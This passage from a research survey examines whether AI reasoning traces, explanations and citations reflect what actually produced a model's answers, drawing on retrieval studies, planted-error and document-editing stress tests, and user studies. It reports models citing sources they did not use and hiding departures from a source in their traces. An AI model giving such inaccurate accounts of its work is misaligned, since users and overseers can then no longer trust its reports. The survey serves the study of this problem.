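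Hard competition problems almost always had at least one step that clearly changed the probability of the final answer, while easier problems had such steps less often. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also links a trace's influence to task difficulty, by planting errors in the reasoning and observing what the model does next. A wrong step is therefore probably a weaker sign of a wrong answer when the question is easy for the model.

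### Citations that support an answer without causing it

A model asked for the capital of Germany may answer "Berlin" from memory and then cite a document that says so. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call such a citation correct, because the document supports the answer, but unfaithful, because it did not cause the answer. A reader cannot tell from the answer and its citation whether the model used the document.

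Researchers tested Command R+, a model its developer had trained to answer from documents. They took short phrases the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added them without any supporting facts to other documents, and asked the question again. When the model repeated the phrase, it cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document was random and 57% of the time if it was relevant but previously uncited.

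Wallat and colleagues say that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. They altered the documents to attract citations, so the figure isn't an estimate for ordinary answers. Their test shows that a matching phrase can lead a model to cite a document, but the answers didn't necessarily come from memory, since documents with the real evidence may still have been in the prompt.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama-3.1-8B. They ran it on simple questions, such as the capital of Uganda, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, and copied internal activity from one run to the other. The decision to cite depended heavily on whether the subject of the question also appeared in the document. The model's internal state at the answer itself was not among the strongest influences. They conclude that a model can decide to cite separately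 from producing the answer, though they studied only one small model.

To find out where a model's answers come from, Abbas and colleagues replaced a value, usually a date, throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. The model had used the passages if it gave the new value, and had answered from memory if it repeated the old one. In one case, the altered passages gave 1866 as the start of the Seljuk Empire, but the model wrote 1037 and cited two of those passages.

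The share of answers that came from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. The four largest models attached a citation to 89% to 100% of these answers, about as often as they did when they used the passages.

The figures partly reflect how believable the replacement was. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters answered from memory 4.6% of the time when the new date was only two to five years off, compared with 16.3% when it was off by more than a century. Ignoring a passage with an impossible date is sensible. About a quarter of the answers from the largest Qwen model, with 14 billion parameters, were more useful because they gave both the passage's value and the one from memory, and flagged the source as apparently wrong.

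Abbas and colleagues also used software that checks whether a passage supports a claim to detect answers that came from the model's memory, but it did no better than chance. They say this is because a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. That can't explain their result, because they had removed the original value from every passage, so no passage agreed. The software missed contradictions that a person comparing 1037 with 1866 would notice. Their explanation does apply to ordinary use, where the passage and the model's memory usually agree, so checking for support can't show which one produced the answer.

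VeriCite has a model extract evidence from one passage at a time, drops statements that the passage does not support, and builds the final answer from the rest. Qian and colleagues report that this greatly improved citations. However, they measured whether the sources supported the statements, and the model could still have produced a statement from memory that happened to match the passage.

A trace may not show that a model has departed from a source. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined models on tasks that required them to stay faithful to a source. In 65.1% of Claude Sonnet's traces, the model argued that the source was misinformation before departing from it, which gave readers a reason they could question. When GPT-4o departed from a source, its trace typically discussed the document's structure without mentioning the departure, so a reader would have no sign that the model had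 replaced the source's content.

### When following the document causes the mistake

A model can also use a document faithfully and be wrong because the document is wrong. After Abbas and colleagues changed the date in passages about the first iPhone, a model wrote that the phone came out in 1967 and cited the passages.

In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often documents make models abandon correct answers. They asked 15 systems questions without documents and kept the questions each system answered correctly. They then supplied documents in which one edited statement supported a particular wrong answer. A strict instruction required the system to treat the documents as the main source of truth even if they seemed mistaken, while a soft one allowed it to rely on its own knowledge. In one example, a system kept its correct answer, *Tomb Raider*, under the soft instruction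 but switched to *Uncharted* under the strict one.

The table shows how often systems gave the planted wrong answer on one set of trivia questions, averaged over three positions of the edited statement.

| System | Soft instruction | Strict instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.9% | 15.9% |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.3% | 20.3% |
| Average of seven systems used through an API, including these two | 9.8% | 21.9% |
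| Average of four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters | 24.5% | 37.0% |
| Average of four models trained as search agents | 37.6% | 48.0% |

Across three sets of questions, the strict instruction raised the average rate by 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points. Some of this increase is compliance, since the instruction told systems to follow documents that looked mistaken. But the instruction had no clear benefit. With unedited documents, average accuracy on the trivia questions differed by half a percentage point or less between the two instructions. In a separate check of two small models, the strict instruction made them abandon more right answers without clearly helping them correct wrong ones.

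These questions favour memory, because each system could already answer them. Someone asking about last week's news needs a system that follows its documents.

Most systems that Zhou and colleagues tested resisted the edited statement more often than they followed it. But in the test by Abbas and colleagues, the Qwen model with 7 billion parameters followed the altered passages for 191 of the 220 values (87%) that it could have given from memory. The results probably differ partly because the tests used different models and questions, and partly because Abbas and colleagues changed the value in every passage. Zhou and colleagues edited only one statement, so other documents may still have supported the right answer.

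A second source could protect users in the same way. Someone who opens only the edited document will find that it supports the wrong answer, so local transparency will seem to confirm the mistake.

### Do people notice unfaithful explanations?

Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, had 99 people imagine they were news reporters choosing a headline with an AI's help. The AI's suggestions came with different kinds of explanation, including some in which the researchers had told the AI to give a false reason. People's trust did not differ significantly between the kinds of explanation when they rated each response separately (p = 0.60), but they ranked responses with false reasons lower when comparing them side by side.

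Palod and colleagues cite this as evidence that people's stated trust doesn't reflect the quality of an explanation, but the evidence is limited. Average ratings were close to 4 out of 5 for every kind of response, which left little room for differences, and headlines have no single right answer. The "genuine" explanations were those the AI gave without being told to lie, so nobody knows whether they were faithful. People may have ranked the false reasons lower because those reasons made less sense. In ordinary use, people would rarely have a second explanation to compare.

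People can even rate an explanation written after the answer as more faithful than the reasoning that came before it. As one measure of faithfulness, Bhambri and colleagues asked whether a model's reasoning was consistent with the facts it had received. Full traces from DeepSeek R1 scored 3.34 out of 5, while explanations that another model wrote afterwards scored 4.29. Only the trace could have influenced the answer. Consistency with the facts is useful, but it doesn't show where an answer came from.

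### Checking an answer with unfaithful evidence

Fok and Weld's argument about verification suggests that faithfulness often doesn't matter. A reliable page stating that every WTO member is a party to GATS confirms that sub-fact, even if the model answered from memory and found the page later.

A page is no less reliable when the model hasn't used it, so Abbas and colleagues go too far when they object that a passage can't confirm a claim it did not produce. Selective citation is a more serious problem. If a system retrieves five passages and cites only the one that agrees with its answer, the user may never see the other four.

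Checking the content also supports only the answer the user has checked. Suppose a system cites a current list of WTO members, and the user assumes the system's answer will change when the list does. If the answer came from memory, the system may repeat the old answer while citing the new list, much as the model did with the Seljuk Empire. A long run of right answers is some evidence that similar answers will be right, but unfaithful explanations don't show when the system will fail.

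*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) judges explanations by whether they help predict what a model will do when its input changes. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing a function that picks a random number. It usually said the function would return a number from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. A programmer could find the mistake by doing the arithmetic, but wouldn't learn when the model would make it again.

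When Karvonen and colleagues renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the number of responses with the error fell from 26 of 30 to 1 of 30. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered it. Someone who knows this can expect trouble with other functions whose input names suggest a range.

Visible reasoning doesn't reliably show what caused a model's answer. Karvonen and colleagues found many behaviours in reasoning models whose causes were hard to predict even with the reasoning trace. They were searching for unexpected behaviour, so their cases are probably harder than average. A user who needs to know whether some detail matters will likely learn more by changing it and asking again several times than by reading the explanation.
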